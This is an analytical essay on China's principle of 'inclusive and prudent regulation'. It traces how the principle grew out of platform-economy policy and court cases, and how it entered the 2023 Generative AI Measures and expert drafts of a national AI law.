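# Inclusive and Prudent Regulation in Chinese AI Law

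## How platform-economy policy produced the principle, 2016 to 2020

Inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管) is a principle of Chinese economic policy and administrative law for business models that existing rules were not designed to cover. Officials call these models new business forms (新业态); early examples were ride-hailing, mobile payment and shared bicycles. Under the principle, regulators should give a new business form time to develop and room to make mistakes, and intervene when and to the extent that the risk to the public requires it. The State Council, China's central government, developed the principle for internet platforms between 2016 and 2020. China has since included it in its rules on artificial intelligence.

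That definition follows the legal scholar Liu Quan (刘权, 2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* ("The rule-of-law logic of inclusive and prudent regulation in the digital economy"). Tolerance keeps the government from intervening at will, while prudence obliges it to supervise at the right time and to the right degree. Chinese lawyers use "prudent" to call for supervision, though English readers can easily take it to mean caution about regulating. When officials let an industry grow unchecked, Liu Quan describes the problem as too much tolerance and too little prudence.

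"Inclusive" is the more misleading word in the translation. The Chinese word, 包容, means to tolerate or bear with something, and does not refer here to bringing in excluded groups. (Chinese uses a different word, 普惠, for the "inclusive" in "inclusive finance".) Du Liqun (杜丽群), an economist at Peking University, uses the phrase in its ordinary sense when she recalls that regulation of the digital economy was at first loose, "inclusive and prudent". "Tolerant and careful" would be a better translation, but "inclusive" remains the usual one.

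The phrase's legal effect depends on the kind of document it appears in. Policy documents (opinions, guidance and work plans) rank lowest, and a government body uses them to instruct the officials below it. Departmental rules (部门规章) rank next; ministries and agencies issue them, and they bind the public. State Council regulations rank above those, and laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank above all three. The State Council can amend its own regulations but has to ask the legislature to amend a law. Under Article 64 of the State Council's *Regulations on Optimizing the Business Environment* (优化营商环境条例, 2019), an agency cannot use a policy document to cut a firm's rights, add to its duties or set conditions for entering a market, unless a law, a regulation or a State Council decision supports it. Under Article 63, a firm that thinks a ministry's rule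 contradicts a law or a State Council regulation can ask the State Council to review the rule.

### From work plan to regulation

Before 2015 it was unclear which regulator a platform belonged to. Chen Hongmin, Chen Zhihong and Yang Yunpeng (陈宏民, 陈志洪, 杨云鹏), in *中国互联网平台的反垄断监管* ("Antitrust regulation of Chinese internet platforms"), recall the arguments over whether a ride-hailing company was a transport firm and whether a restaurant-review site was in catering. From the second half of 2015 ministries began to assign platforms to the industries they served. They then separated the newcomers from the incumbents. Ride-hailing platforms could run only cars booked online, while taxi companies kept the business of picking up passengers who hailed them on the street. This settled who would regulate platforms, but not how strictly.

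The State Council first responded in a plan for cutting red tape, *Key Focus of the Work of Promoting the Reform of Streamlining Administration* (2016), dated 23 May. The plan was mostly about removing permits. It set a target of abolishing more than 50 approval items that year and cutting the number of business investment projects that needed central approval to less than a tenth of the original figure. The State Council also told officials to "explore prudent supervision" of new internet and sharing-economy businesses. According to Liu Quan, the instruction divided these businesses into two groups. Where officials could not yet judge a business, they could monitor and analyse it first and let it develop. Where the potential risk was large, they had to supervise strictly. A business can be both hard to judge and potentially dangerous, and the wording suggests that strict supervision should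 then take priority, because it was mandatory and waiting was optional. Liu Quan regards this instruction as a rough form of the principle, which did not yet have its name.

Eight months later, on 13 January 2017, the State Council General Office (国务院办公厅, 2017) issued an opinion on new sources of economic growth. Its tenth item was to "explore a dynamic inclusive and prudent regulatory system". Liu Quan identifies this as the first explicit use of the principle's name. The General Office assigned the first task under that item to fourteen agencies, including the central bank, the transport ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

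Under the opinion, regulators were also to move away from detailed rules for each matter and towards "trigger-style management", in which they set "safety valves" and red lines in advance and act when a business reaches them. They were not to rush new technologies onto the negative list, the official list of sectors that the state closes or restricts. They were to tolerate business forms at an early stage and develop proper rules for those that had grown large and influential. In sensitive fields, the General Office allowed an industry or firm to apply for regulators to monitor a product that was still in development or did not fit the existing rules. Regulators would then work out how to supervise the product while its developers worked on it. Although this founding text was written to promote growth, it also called for early-warning systems and heavier punitive damages.

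The wording took a while to settle. A State Council opinion on entrepreneurship (国务院, 2017) referred to a "prudent regulatory mechanism that tolerates innovation", which makes tolerance a feature of prudent regulation rather than a separate principle alongside it. But the four-character phrase 包容审慎 became the standard wording. Also in 2017, eight central agencies led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, used it in guidance on the sharing economy. In August, ten agencies led by the transport ministry told local governments to "implement inclusive and prudent regulation" of shared bicycles.

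Two policy documents of 2019 gave the principle its most concrete tool, the observation period (观察期). The first was a State Council opinion on supervising firms after they enter a market, and the second was a General Office opinion on the platform economy. In Liu Quan's account, the State Council again based the response on how well officials understood a business. If they understood it and it had prospects, they should guide it towards orderly growth. If they could not yet understand it, they should set an observation period, deal promptly with any problems, and never simply shut the business down or leave it alone. The State Council did not specify how long the period should last. Liu Quan thinks the length should depend on the particular innovation and the local regulator's capability, and that the period should end early if the risks become clear or the firm crosses a safety line.

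The principle, until then a matter of policy, became a legal term on 1 January 2020, when the State Council's Regulations on Optimizing the Business Environment took effect. Article 55 requires governments and their departments to apply inclusive and prudent regulation to new technologies, industries, business forms and business models, on the principle of encouraging innovation. They must set rules and standards for each type of activity according to its nature, and leave enough room for development while ensuring quality and safety. They may neither simply ban new activities nor leave them unregulated. The state news agency Xinhua (新华社), in *公布《优化营商环境条例》* (2019), presented the Regulations as a way to make binding the reforms that had proved effective in practice.

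Article 55 imposes a duty backed by only a weak sanction. The State Council did not define the principle in the Regulations or give a test for when room is "enough" or a ban too "simple". Article 69 lists the conduct for which officials answer. Its ten specific entries cover things like breaking promises to firms, charging unlawful fees and steering business to a favoured intermediary, but not banning a new business too hastily or ignoring it. Those two failures fall at most under the eleventh entry, a catch-all for other failures to improve the business environment. Article 7 also gives officials some protection when they try things, because it allows leniency towards local governments and departments whose experiments in this area go wrong, if they meet certain conditions.

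Drafters of lower-ranking rules could now copy the phrase from a State Council regulation, as they did, for example, in Article 4 of the 2021 measures on supervising online trading. Provincial legislatures also used it. Guizhou had put it in a regulation on big-data security in 2019, and Zhejiang included it in one on the digital economy in 2020.

### The Jinan ride-hailing case

While ministries were refining the wording, a court in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, had to decide how tolerance applied to Chen Chao, a ride-hailing driver. The city's passenger transport management centre had treated his work as running a taxi service without a licence, fined him 20,000 yuan and confiscated the takings. The dispute, which Chinese lawyers call the "first ride-hailing case" (专车第一案), reached the Jinan Intermediate People's Court on appeal in 2017.

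The appeal court agreed with the transport centre that Chen had broken the rules by not having the required licence, but it held that the penalty could not stand. In the judgment, as Liu Quan quotes it, the court reasoned that when something new helps to meet a social need and encourages innovation and enterprise, an official assessing its social harm must consider the existing rules and also give full weight to how the public feels about it. Liu Quan restates this as an argument about proportionality, the requirement that a penalty fit the harm. On this view, Chen's conduct did little damage in a sharing economy, and a heavy fine neither protected the new form of business nor served passengers.

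The court kept the licensing rule but changed the consequence of breaking it. Tolerance would mostly work this way in the years that followed, with regulators still treating the conduct as a breach but punishing it lightly or not at all. This helped the driver in the case, but it is much less use to the next driver, who still has no licence and cannot know whether another official or judge will read public feeling the same way. The standard is also a bit odd, because public feeling reflects how popular a service is, and a popular service can carry risks that its users do not see.

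Ride-hailing was legalised by a different route, under rules that were more prudent than tolerant. In 2016 the General Office recognised it as a kind of taxi service, and seven ministries then required permits for the platform, the driver and the car. Some cities added conditions on the driver's household registration and education, or on the car's number plate and engine size. Many drivers carried on without the permits, according to Liu Quan, so the gap between rules and practice seen in Chen Chao's case remained.

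### Observation periods and leniency lists

Local market regulators turned the principle into administrative routine. Jilin province's Administration for Industry and Commerce offered an observation period in 2018, the year before the State Council wrote the term into national policy. The period lasted one to two years and covered newly established businesses in the "four news" (new technologies, industries, business forms and models). Laoshan, a district of Qingdao, adopted the same length in 2020. It is hard to tell from the dates alone whether the State Council took the idea from Jilin, though that would fit Xinhua's description of the Regulations as practice turned into law.

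Liu Quan notes that many local governments exclude from their versions of the principle anything that laws or rules expressly prohibit and anything that endangers public safety, life or health. They also tend to be selective about which firms they tolerate. Laoshan reserved its observation period mainly for firms that fitted the government's industrial policy, which makes it partly a form of business promotion. *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践* ("Administrative-law theory and Chinese practice of inclusive and prudent regulation") connects such practices with the logic of a developmental state, which puts growth first, and finds that local practice often fails to balance inclusiveness with prudence.

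The other local tool was the leniency list, which protects anyone who commits a listed minor offence, rather than protecting a particular firm for a time as an observation period does. In 2020, Chengdu's market regulator issued three lists of offences, covering those that would bring no penalty, a lighter penalty within the legal range, or a reduced penalty below that range. Jilin's "four lists" (四张清单) of the same year covered those three categories and added a fourth, for cases in which officials would not use compulsory measures such as sealing premises or seizing goods. Shanxi province published a trial list in 2021 with 81 penalty items in market regulation for which officials could waive punishment.

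Shanxi's 81-item list is probably more useful to a small trader than Article 55, because the trader can read it in advance. It resolves part of the difficulty left by the Chen Chao judgment. The national legislature took the same approach in 2021, when it revised the Administrative Penalty Law to provide for waiving penalties for harmless breaches, some first offences and breaches without fault. But the list contains only promises, and does not show how often inspectors in Shanxi waived a fine or whether the firms that benefited were doing anything new. By this point, a principle that began with ride-hailing apps had also become a general policy of leniency toward minor offences.

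### WeChat and shared bicycles

Officials supported the principle largely with success stories. The WeChat story comes from a June 2017 article in the *Guangzhou Daily*, the newspaper of the city's Party committee, under a headline warning that without tolerance and prudence there would be no next WeChat. According to the article, when the messaging app was new, people worried about what users would say on it, about mobile payments and about the small traders who sold through it. The government decided to "take a look" before regulating, and an industry grew up around the app.

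Five days later the *People's Daily* printed a speech by Li Keqiang, then premier, to the World Economic Forum's summer meeting. Li credited inclusive and prudent regulation with the quick and healthy growth of e-commerce, mobile payment and shared bicycles. He headed the State Council, which was promoting the principle, and his audience was investors and executives. He spoke in late June, more than a month before the ten agencies issued their guidance on shared bicycles. Liu Quan, who repeats both stories, credits that guidance with bringing order to an industry known for badly parked bicycles and risks to users' money and data. Liu also credits it with easing congestion and travel over the "last mile" between station and home.

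The growth was real, but these accounts are much weaker evidence of what caused it. WeChat launched in 2011, six years before the General Office coined the phrase, so they apply the principle retroactively to a decision that officials made without it. None of them compares WeChat or the bicycles with a similar business that regulators licensed early. They also include only successes and leave out peer-to-peer lending platforms, which regulators had treated with the same tolerance. Those platforms collapsed in a wave in 2018, and their investors lost their savings.

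## What platform failures taught legal scholars, 2018 to 2024

Peer-to-peer lending is the hardest case for defenders of inclusive and prudent regulation. The platforms matched savers with borrowers online, without a bank in between. Paipaidai (拍拍贷), the first in China, opened in 2007, and regulators tolerated it and the many that followed. Much of internet finance in those years needed no licence or even registration, according to Liu Quan, and online lending could become a cover for illegal fundraising, fraud or money laundering. The sector collapsed in 2018, though Liu Quan gives no total for investors' losses.

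Liu Quan judges that officials were too tolerant of online lending and not prudent enough, but adds that it was very hard to know when to step in. That excuse seems weak for lending. Eleven years passed between Paipaidai's launch and the collapse, while the observation periods that local regulators later offered lasted one or two years. Fraud and illegal fundraising were familiar dangers, even if the websites were new. The central bank also knew about the industry by 2015, when it and nine other bodies issued guidance on internet finance, as Chen Hongmin and colleagues record.

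Nanjing similarly supported long-term flat rental companies such as Danke (蛋壳公寓) until their business model failed. *新兴业态包容性监管的生态变迁与体系创新* ("Ecosystem transition and system innovation of inclusive regulation for emerging industries"), a case study in a Beihang University journal, credits tolerance with helping the industry grow, but finds that regulators had neither updated their methods nor coordinated with each other by the time an outside shock hit.

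### Coin offerings, face recognition and ride-hailing

In 2017, while peer-to-peer lending was still growing, the central bank took the opposite approach to initial coin offerings, in which a firm raises money by selling digital tokens. It and six other agencies ordered all such offerings to stop immediately. Liu Quan lists the same dangers for coin offerings and online lending (illegal fundraising, fraud and money laundering), yet doubts that a blanket ban was the best response. Germany assessed tokens case by case, the United States treated some offerings as public sales of securities, and Singapore and Australia classified tokens by the rights they carried. China therefore had alternatives, though these examples don't show that investors in those countries did well. After the lending collapse, the ban is easier to defend than Liu Quan allows.

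The main difficulty with face recognition is that regulators cannot undo a period of tolerance, because people cannot replace their faces as they would a password. The technology spread in China before the country had dedicated rules for it. The European Union's data protection regulation covered face data from 2018, and San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019. China's Supreme People's Court issued its first interpretation on the subject in July 2021. A month later the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which classes face data as sensitive, but companies and public bodies had already collected a great deal of it. Liu Quan leaves open whether regulators were too tolerant, which seems likely given these dates.

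The Peking University economist Huang Yiping (2021), in *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*, lists weak protection of individual rights and data privacy as one of three advantages that helped Chinese platforms grow so large. If that is right, part of the growth that officials credited to good regulation came from leaving users poorly protected.

Ride-hailing was regulated too lightly at first and then too heavily. Initially anyone with a driving licence and a car could register, and the platforms competed for customers with subsidies and price cuts. Regulators then required permits for the platform, the driver and the car. After the transport ministry published its draft rules in October 2015, Gao Qinwei, Fu Weigang and Wu Tao (高秦伟, 傅蔚冈, 吴韬, 2016) criticised them in *"网络约租车规制中的法律问题"专题笔谈* ("Legal issues in the regulation of online car hire"). Gao thought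 that the market could deal with most of the problems and that the government need not intervene directly yet. Fu thought the rules were mainly meant to protect taxi companies. Wu wanted to reform the taxi system first, by removing limits on the number of taxis.

The final rules, in force from November 2016, also had a doubtful legal basis. *网络预约出租汽车经营服务行政许可设定权分析* ("The power to set licences for online-booked taxi services") by Shen Fujun (沈福俊, 2016) traces the permits to a taxi licence that the State Council created by decision in 2004. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a licence created by decision is only temporary. Shen wanted a proper State Council regulation covering both taxis and ride-hailing.

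Drivers without permits are still a problem. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong (刘勇, 张瑞祺, 周绍东, 2026) studied drivers in four cities for *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* ("A political-economy analysis of platform labour control"). They found that household-registration limits and compliance thresholds still produced a grey market in Beijing. In Zibo and Wuhu, where supervision was looser, drivers wore each other down through competition. So neither approach had produced a stable market ten years after the rules.

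### The antitrust campaign and the return to "normalised" supervision

Regulators were also slow to apply competition law to platforms. The Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2008. But by the end of October 2020, mainland authorities had not publicly penalised any Chinese internet company under it, according to Liu Xu (刘旭, 2023) in *中國互聯網行業反壟斷監管常態化的挑戰* ("The challenges of normalising antitrust supervision of China's internet industry").

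Chinese regulators took five years to open a public case against the e-commerce company Alibaba. In November 2015 its rival JD.com reported it for making merchants choose between the two companies' sites, a practice Chinese lawyers call "choose one of two" (二选一). The regulator at the time opened no public case. Four years later its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation, promised to investigate such conduct at a suitable time. It opened a case against Alibaba on 24 December 2020 and in April 2021 fined the company 18.228 billion yuan, or 4% of a year's sales. That October it fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.442 billion yuan for the same practice.

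Liu Xu concludes that warnings and persuasion don't make large platforms obey the law. Alibaba stopped the practice only when the investigation began, and its accounts show that it then cut its fees to keep merchants. The harm from a merger is harder to reverse. Didi bought Uber's Chinese business in August 2016, and Chen Hongmin and colleagues put its resulting share of the ride-hailing market at nearly 90%. The market regulator said in 2018 that it was investigating the deal, but it had published no result by June 2023, when Liu Xu doubted that anyone could still restore the competition that the deal had removed.

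Chen Hongmin and colleagues are more relaxed about size and propose being "lenient on scale, strict on conduct", because passengers benefit when most cars are on one platform. With ten platforms of equal size, a passenger at rush hour would wait five minutes on one app, give up and try the next. The argument works well for exclusive dealing, which a regulator can order a company to stop. It is less convincing for mergers, where size makes later misconduct possible. The economists themselves would limit size where regulators cannot yet control conduct.

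In November 2021, while the campaign was still under way, Huang warned against "campaign-style supervision" and argued that monopoly might not yet be a prominent problem, since a platform with a large market share could still face new rivals. In April 2022 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for ending the "special rectification" of platforms and moving to "normalised supervision" (常态化监管). Liu Hang and Wu Hemao (刘航, 巫和懋) quote the decision in *如何把握平台经济"常态化监管"的重点?* ("What should normalised supervision of the platform economy focus on?"). That December the Party's annual economic conference dropped its slogan about preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital" and promised to support platforms.

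It is not very clear what "normalised" supervision requires. The head of the antitrust bureau said in 2023 that it included warning talks and guidance as well as penalties. In a second article, *如何从信息经济学角度思考对平台经济实施监管?* ("How to think about platform regulation from information economics"), Wu Hemao and Liu Hang (2022) argue that antitrust regulators should intervene only once they can prove harm to competition and a clear loss to society. That is a demanding standard after the five-year wait over Alibaba. In *平台监管理念转向溯源与演进* ("The origins and evolution of platform regulation concepts"), Qian Guiming and Yang Zhen (钱贵明, 阳镇, 2025) treat inclusive and prudent regulation, rectification and normalised supervision as successive stages, and find that the latest inherited many features of the earlier two.

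But inclusive and prudent regulation remained official policy through the years of inaction and the campaign that followed. The national legislature approved a five-year plan calling for it in March 2021, after the Alibaba case opened and before the fine.

### Why the principle is hard to apply

In a 2022 article, Liu Quan tries to explain how this can happen and what the law could do about it. Officials have to decide whether, when and how to intervene. People disagree about whether to intervene because they have different attitudes to technology. Some would regulate only when a particular harm is very likely and serious enough, while others prefer to be safe because the damage may be irreversible. Liu Quan doubts that argument can reconcile the two views.

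Regulation is difficult to time. An official who acts early may misunderstand the business and stifle it, while one who waits may find that it has millions of users who don't want it regulated, even if the harm is obvious and widespread. Even a well-timed measure can soon go out of date, and regulators tend to reuse the tools they applied to the previous industry, as they did when they required taxi-style permits for ride-hailing.

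Lawyers call a phrase like "inclusive and prudent" an indeterminate legal concept (不确定法律概念), which means officials have to decide what it requires case by case. Two officials can therefore treat the same breach differently and both claim to follow the principle. The principle even requires some unequal treatment, since regulators should distinguish between business models and between stages of development. Liu Quan defends this as substantive equality, but accepts that it makes it harder for firms to predict how they will be treated. Wide discretion can also lead to selective enforcement or enforcement to raise revenue.

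Officials may be punished for tolerating a business that later collapses, but stifling one that might have succeeded leaves little evidence. Some regulators therefore prefer to over-regulate, according to Liu Quan. Others simply respond to one policy document by issuing another.

### Liu Quan's remedies

Liu Quan proposes five remedies. The first is to delay writing rules while an industry's direction is unclear but keep monitoring the risks, as in an observation period.

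Under the second, officials would involve the people affected in their decisions through hearings and consultation, and publish an analysis of each proposed measure's good and bad effects. Outsiders could challenge the analysis, and officials would revise the measure as the industry changed.

The third is to run trials. In a regulatory sandbox (监管沙盒), firms apply to test a product under relaxed rules without fear of heavy penalties, while the regulator watches and limits the risk. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started the first in 2015. China's central bank began a version for financial technology in 2019, and five agencies announced one for vehicle safety in February 2022. Because regulators work closely with firms, they may come to serve the firms' interests, so Liu Quan would have an independent body evaluate the results.

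Fault tolerance (容错), the fourth remedy, applies to firms and officials. A firm that has broken a rule could sign a settlement, fix its compliance system and, after a probation period, receive a lighter penalty or none. For officials, Party policy already distinguishes between mistakes made through inexperience and knowing violations, between experiments that no superior had restricted and acts that defied an express ban, and between unintended errors made in promoting development and the pursuit of private gain. Liu Quan wants detailed procedures so that officials use this protection without abusing it.

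The fifth is review by other officials and by courts. Officials would check whether an agency had the power to make a rule. They would also conduct a "fair competition review" (公平竞争审查) to check whether the measure restricted market entry or trade between regions, or affected firms' costs or conduct. Courts would ask whether a decision was reasonable as well as lawful. Some judges were already sympathetic. Cheng Hu (程琥), vice-president of a Beijing intermediate court, recommends "inclusive and prudent" as a guiding principle for ride-hailing cases in *我国网约车监管中的法律价值冲突及其整合* ("Conflicts of legal values in China's ride-hailing regulation and their integration").

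This programme's use of delay, trials and fault tolerance gives officials more discretion, though discretion is one of the things Liu Quan set out to control. The article even says the principle inherently means that officials need not always enforce strictly or pursue every breach. Controlling their discretion therefore depends heavily on open procedures and outside review, but Liu Quan mostly cites provisions that allow these and gives few examples of review changing a rule.

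### The four-step test and a local rule for drivers

The most usable part of the proposal is a test for choosing between regulatory measures. It adapts the proportionality principle of administrative law. The traditional version has three steps, as Dong Yan (董妍) explains in *基本原则在行政裁判中的适用* ("Applying basic principles in administrative judgments"), and some scholars add an examination of the purpose at the start. Liu Quan's version has four:

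1. Set a reasonable purpose, considering local economic development, public expectations and the cost of regulating.
2. Choose measures that have a real connection with that purpose.
3. Among measures that would achieve it equally well, take the one that burdens firms least.
4. Compare costs with benefits, and reject the measure if the harm is out of proportion to the good.

One example, not Liu Quan's own, is a rule Beijing proposed in 2016 that would let only people with local household registration (户口) drive for ride-hailing platforms. Household registration ties each person to an official home district, and migrants may live in a city for years without obtaining it there. Chengdu's plan also accepted outsiders who held a local residence permit. China Daily's *Chengdu good example for managing car-hailing* (2016) preferred Chengdu's plan and suggested that Beijing's restriction might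 be invalid under the Administrative Licensing Law.

Suppose the city's purpose is passenger safety, which easily passes the first step. The rule is harder to justify at the second, because registration shows where someone officially belongs, not how they drive. The city could argue that locals are easier to trace after an accident, which gives the rule some connection to safety, but it would probably fail the third step. Requiring a residence permit and checking criminal and driving records would achieve the same purpose and exclude fewer people. At the fourth step, the city would have to count drivers' lost income, passengers' longer waits, and the drivers who keep working illegally and avoid safety checks, as Beijing's grey market suggests some would.

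If the purpose is to reduce traffic, the rule passes the second step, because excluding most migrants would probably reduce the number of cars. A limit on vehicle permits might reduce traffic more fairly, but the third step only compares measures that work equally well, and the city could reply that its own rule is simpler to enforce. If the stated purpose were to discourage migrants from settling in the city, the rule would fit it very well. The outcome would then depend on whether that purpose is reasonable, which is the question on which the test gives the least guidance. The method is still useful because it makes a city state its purpose, which a court or a competitor can then dispute.

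### Critics from competition and administrative law

As early as 2017, Huang, Yin and Zhou, three lawyers at a Chinese firm, looked to antitrust law and fair competition review to reduce the anti-competitive effects of the new ride-hailing rules. Liu Nailiang (刘乃梁) made a broader argument in a 2019 article in *Law Review* (法学评论), which Liu Quan quotes. Liu Nailiang argued that the early free-for-all brought disorderly competition and left the industry more concentrated, and that high entry requirements then held competition back. Liu Quan largely accepts this and responds by including fair competition review among the remedies. Such review would help against a rule like the one for drivers, but not where officials have done nothing, because there is no measure to review.

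In a 2022 article in a Xi'an Jiaotong University journal, Qian Guiming, Yang Zhen and Chen Jin (陈劲) questioned the logic of platform regulation. Liu Quan reports that one of their concerns was that regions treat platforms differently because of local protectionism or differing levels of development, which can discourage innovation and encourage destructive competition. Different businesses do need different rules, so it makes sense to treat a lending site differently from a bicycle company, but that does little to justify treating the same company differently in two cities.

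Lu Chao (卢超, 2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote the article mentioned earlier that links unbalanced local practice to a growth-first state. Lu still sees the principle as a serious idea, with roots in theories of responsive enforcement, cooperation with industry and regulation by experiment. But it needs mature administrative law and capable agencies to work, and the Chinese practice Lu describes falls short. One reply is that the pursuit of growth explains only some of the failures. A local government set on growth might well reserve its observation period for favoured industries, as Laoshan did. But protecting incumbents and avoiding blame probably explain better than growth why cities shut out willing drivers and why the central bank banned coin offerings.

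In *包容审慎监管视角下平台经济竞争失序的法治应对* ("Legal responses to disorderly competition in the platform economy"), Wang Yongqiang (王永强, 2024) blames industry regulators for the disorder. Wang argues that they led the supervision of platforms but cared more about managing their industries than about competition law, which let platforms exploit the businesses that depended on them, block links to rivals and buy up potential competitors. Wang credits inclusive and prudent regulation with helping the platform economy grow quickly, but proposes to address the disorder by coordinating the two main competition statutes, ranking the rules on access between platforms and grading merger reviews.

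Sun Jin and Cai Qianmeng (孙晋, 蔡倩梦, 2023) had already answered this kind of criticism in *公平竞争原则下数字平台治理的规则补正* ("Correcting the rules of digital platform governance under the principle of fair competition"). They write that inclusive and prudent regulation never meant no regulation or weak regulation, so the remedy is to apply it actively. This reading fits the official texts, which had called for supervision from the start. It also makes the principle very hard to fault, because its defenders can describe any failure as a misapplication.

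The competition agency, like the industry regulators, waited when JD.com complained to it about Alibaba. Liu Xu points to a shortage of staff as a practical reason for such delays. The central antitrust bureau had fewer than 50 posts in 2021, while Germany's cartel office employed 408 people. Liu Xu estimated that even after a reorganisation and two rounds of hiring, the Chinese bureau would have no more than 80 enforcement staff at the end of 2023.

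## How the principle entered AI rules and draft AI laws, 2019 to 2024

In many of the platform failures, including the long delays over Alibaba and Didi, regulators acted too slowly. Agile governance (敏捷治理) is meant to address this kind of problem. Under it, regulators work with the firms and experts concerned to adjust rules quickly and repeatedly, rather than trying to settle everything in one fixed text.

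The World Economic Forum introduced the term "agile governance" in a white paper in January 2018. Jie Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* quotes its definition: policy-making that is "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable" and no longer done by governments alone. "Inclusive" here means bringing more people in. In June 2019, an expert committee convened by China's science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and, last, agile governance. The committee called for finding and dealing with risks promptly while the technology develops, and for continuing research into the dangers of more advanced systems.

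Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired that committee. Two months later, Xue and Zhao Jing published *走向敏捷治理* ("Towards agile governance"), which applied the idea to emerging industries in general. The government has kept using the term, which Hua finds in China's October 2023 proposals for global AI governance and in a national standards committee's September 2024 safety framework.

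Officials often use the two ideas together, but inclusive and prudent regulation is about how much to tolerate and when to intervene, while agile governance is about how fast to revise the rules and whom to involve. Regulators tolerated peer-to-peer lending but did not act quickly on it. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024) recounts the platform crackdown, which was quick but not tolerant. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they issued jointly with a bank. The next day, the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the largest financial technology company in the world. These actions were fast, but they involved little of the cooperation with firms that agile governance is supposed to include.

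### The Generative AI Measures

Central rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, called for a graded approach, and Shenzhen and Shanghai then wrote one into local regulations covering AI in general. Under Article 66 of Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on promoting the AI industry, high-risk applications need an assessment in advance, while medium- and low-risk ones need only disclosure beforehand and tracking afterwards. Neither city explained how to decide which risk group an application belongs in. Angela Zhang thinks they left this open to avoid holding the industry back, and perhaps also to avoid conflict with a later national law.

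The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Seven agencies, including the ministries for science and for industry, issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Generative AI Measures) on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August. In Article 3, the agencies added a phrase that was not in the April draft, committing the state to "inclusive and prudent" and "classified and graded" regulation (包容审慎和分类分级监管). Together, these terms imply that a service should get more or less tolerance depending on its type and risk. The agencies did not set out the grades, however. Under Article 16, they are to write the grading rules or guidelines later, so in 2023 the grading was still unfinished nationally, as it was in Shenzhen.

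The other changes between April and July show more clearly what the phrase meant in practice. The draft already dealt with services offered to the public, but the agencies then explicitly excluded companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The Measures therefore do not apply to a bank that runs a model for its own staff.

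The accuracy duties changed more. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and required providers to guarantee the accuracy and objectivity of their training data. No developer of a language model could have promised that. Under the final text, providers have to take effective measures to improve accuracy, which Angela Zhang describes as a move from strict adherence to something closer to a negligence standard. The agencies also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. Providers could now respond to user misconduct with a warning or limits on some functions, whereas the draft had required them to suspend or end the service.

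The draft also included a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for providers who refused to correct a breach or committed a serious one, in cases that no other law covered. The final version has no fine of its own. Providers that break other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, still face the penalties in those laws, and officials can still suspend a service, which would hurt a large company far more than a 100,000 yuan fine.

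The agencies kept the strictest part of the draft. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and providers must uphold "core socialist values". Angela Zhang calls this a licensing requirement and says no other country had one for such services. The requirement did not delay the large companies for long. The CAC cleared eleven firms on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, and more than 40 models had approval by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang in December 2023 that many firms now only had to register their assessment with a local CAC office.

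So officials were tolerant of false answers but prudent about political content. Angela Zhang concludes that recent Chinese AI rules "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly signal to investors, courts and other regulators that the government wants the industry to grow. She infers from the changes in the final text that the agencies promoting AI had won an argument with the CAC. Her inference is plausible given who signed that text, though she has no record of the negotiations.

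### Two drafts of an AI law

The Generative AI Measures are a fairly narrow departmental rule. In June 2023 the State Council said it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the legislature, and two groups of academics wrote their own versions, which have no official force. Graham Webster's introduction to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes a discouraging precedent. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request. The effort then stalled for years, and little of the draft survived in the law that took effect in 2021.

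CASS also produced the first AI draft, under Zhou Hui (周辉), and DigiChina published it in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Seven academics and researchers, including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, wrote the second, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Both groups adopted inclusive and prudent regulation near the start of their drafts and then tried to attach duties to it.

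| | CASS model law 1.0 (August 2023) | Zhang Linghan and colleagues (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The principle | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| Strictest treatment | A permit before developing or offering anything on a "negative list" (Articles 23–32) | Extra duties for "critical AI" once officials have identified it (Articles 50–57 and 62) |
| Other AI | Provider files details within 10 working days of launch (Article 44) | Risk assessment before launch (Article 42) |
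| Sandbox | Regulator must set one up and publish the entry conditions and liability reductions (Article 56) | Pilots with relief on entry conditions, audits and liability (Article 66) |
| Reduced liability | A list of minor breaches that carry no penalty (Article 55); exemption for firms whose compliance system passes an evaluation (Article 69) | Penalties may be cut or waived for firms with a working compliance system that cooperate and correct the breach (Article 93) |
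| Highest general fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Article 82) |

The CASS group's draft would require companies to get the regulator's approval before working on anything on the negative list. An applicant would need a Chinese citizen in charge, expert staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan, among other things. The regulator would normally have to decide within 45 days of accepting a complete application. This is quite strict for a law that promises tolerance, since it would stop some research before it began. How strict depends on the list, which the group left the regulator to write. Jason Zhou, of the consultancy Concordia AI, makes this point in the DigiChina discussion and calls writing the list a challenging task for regulators.

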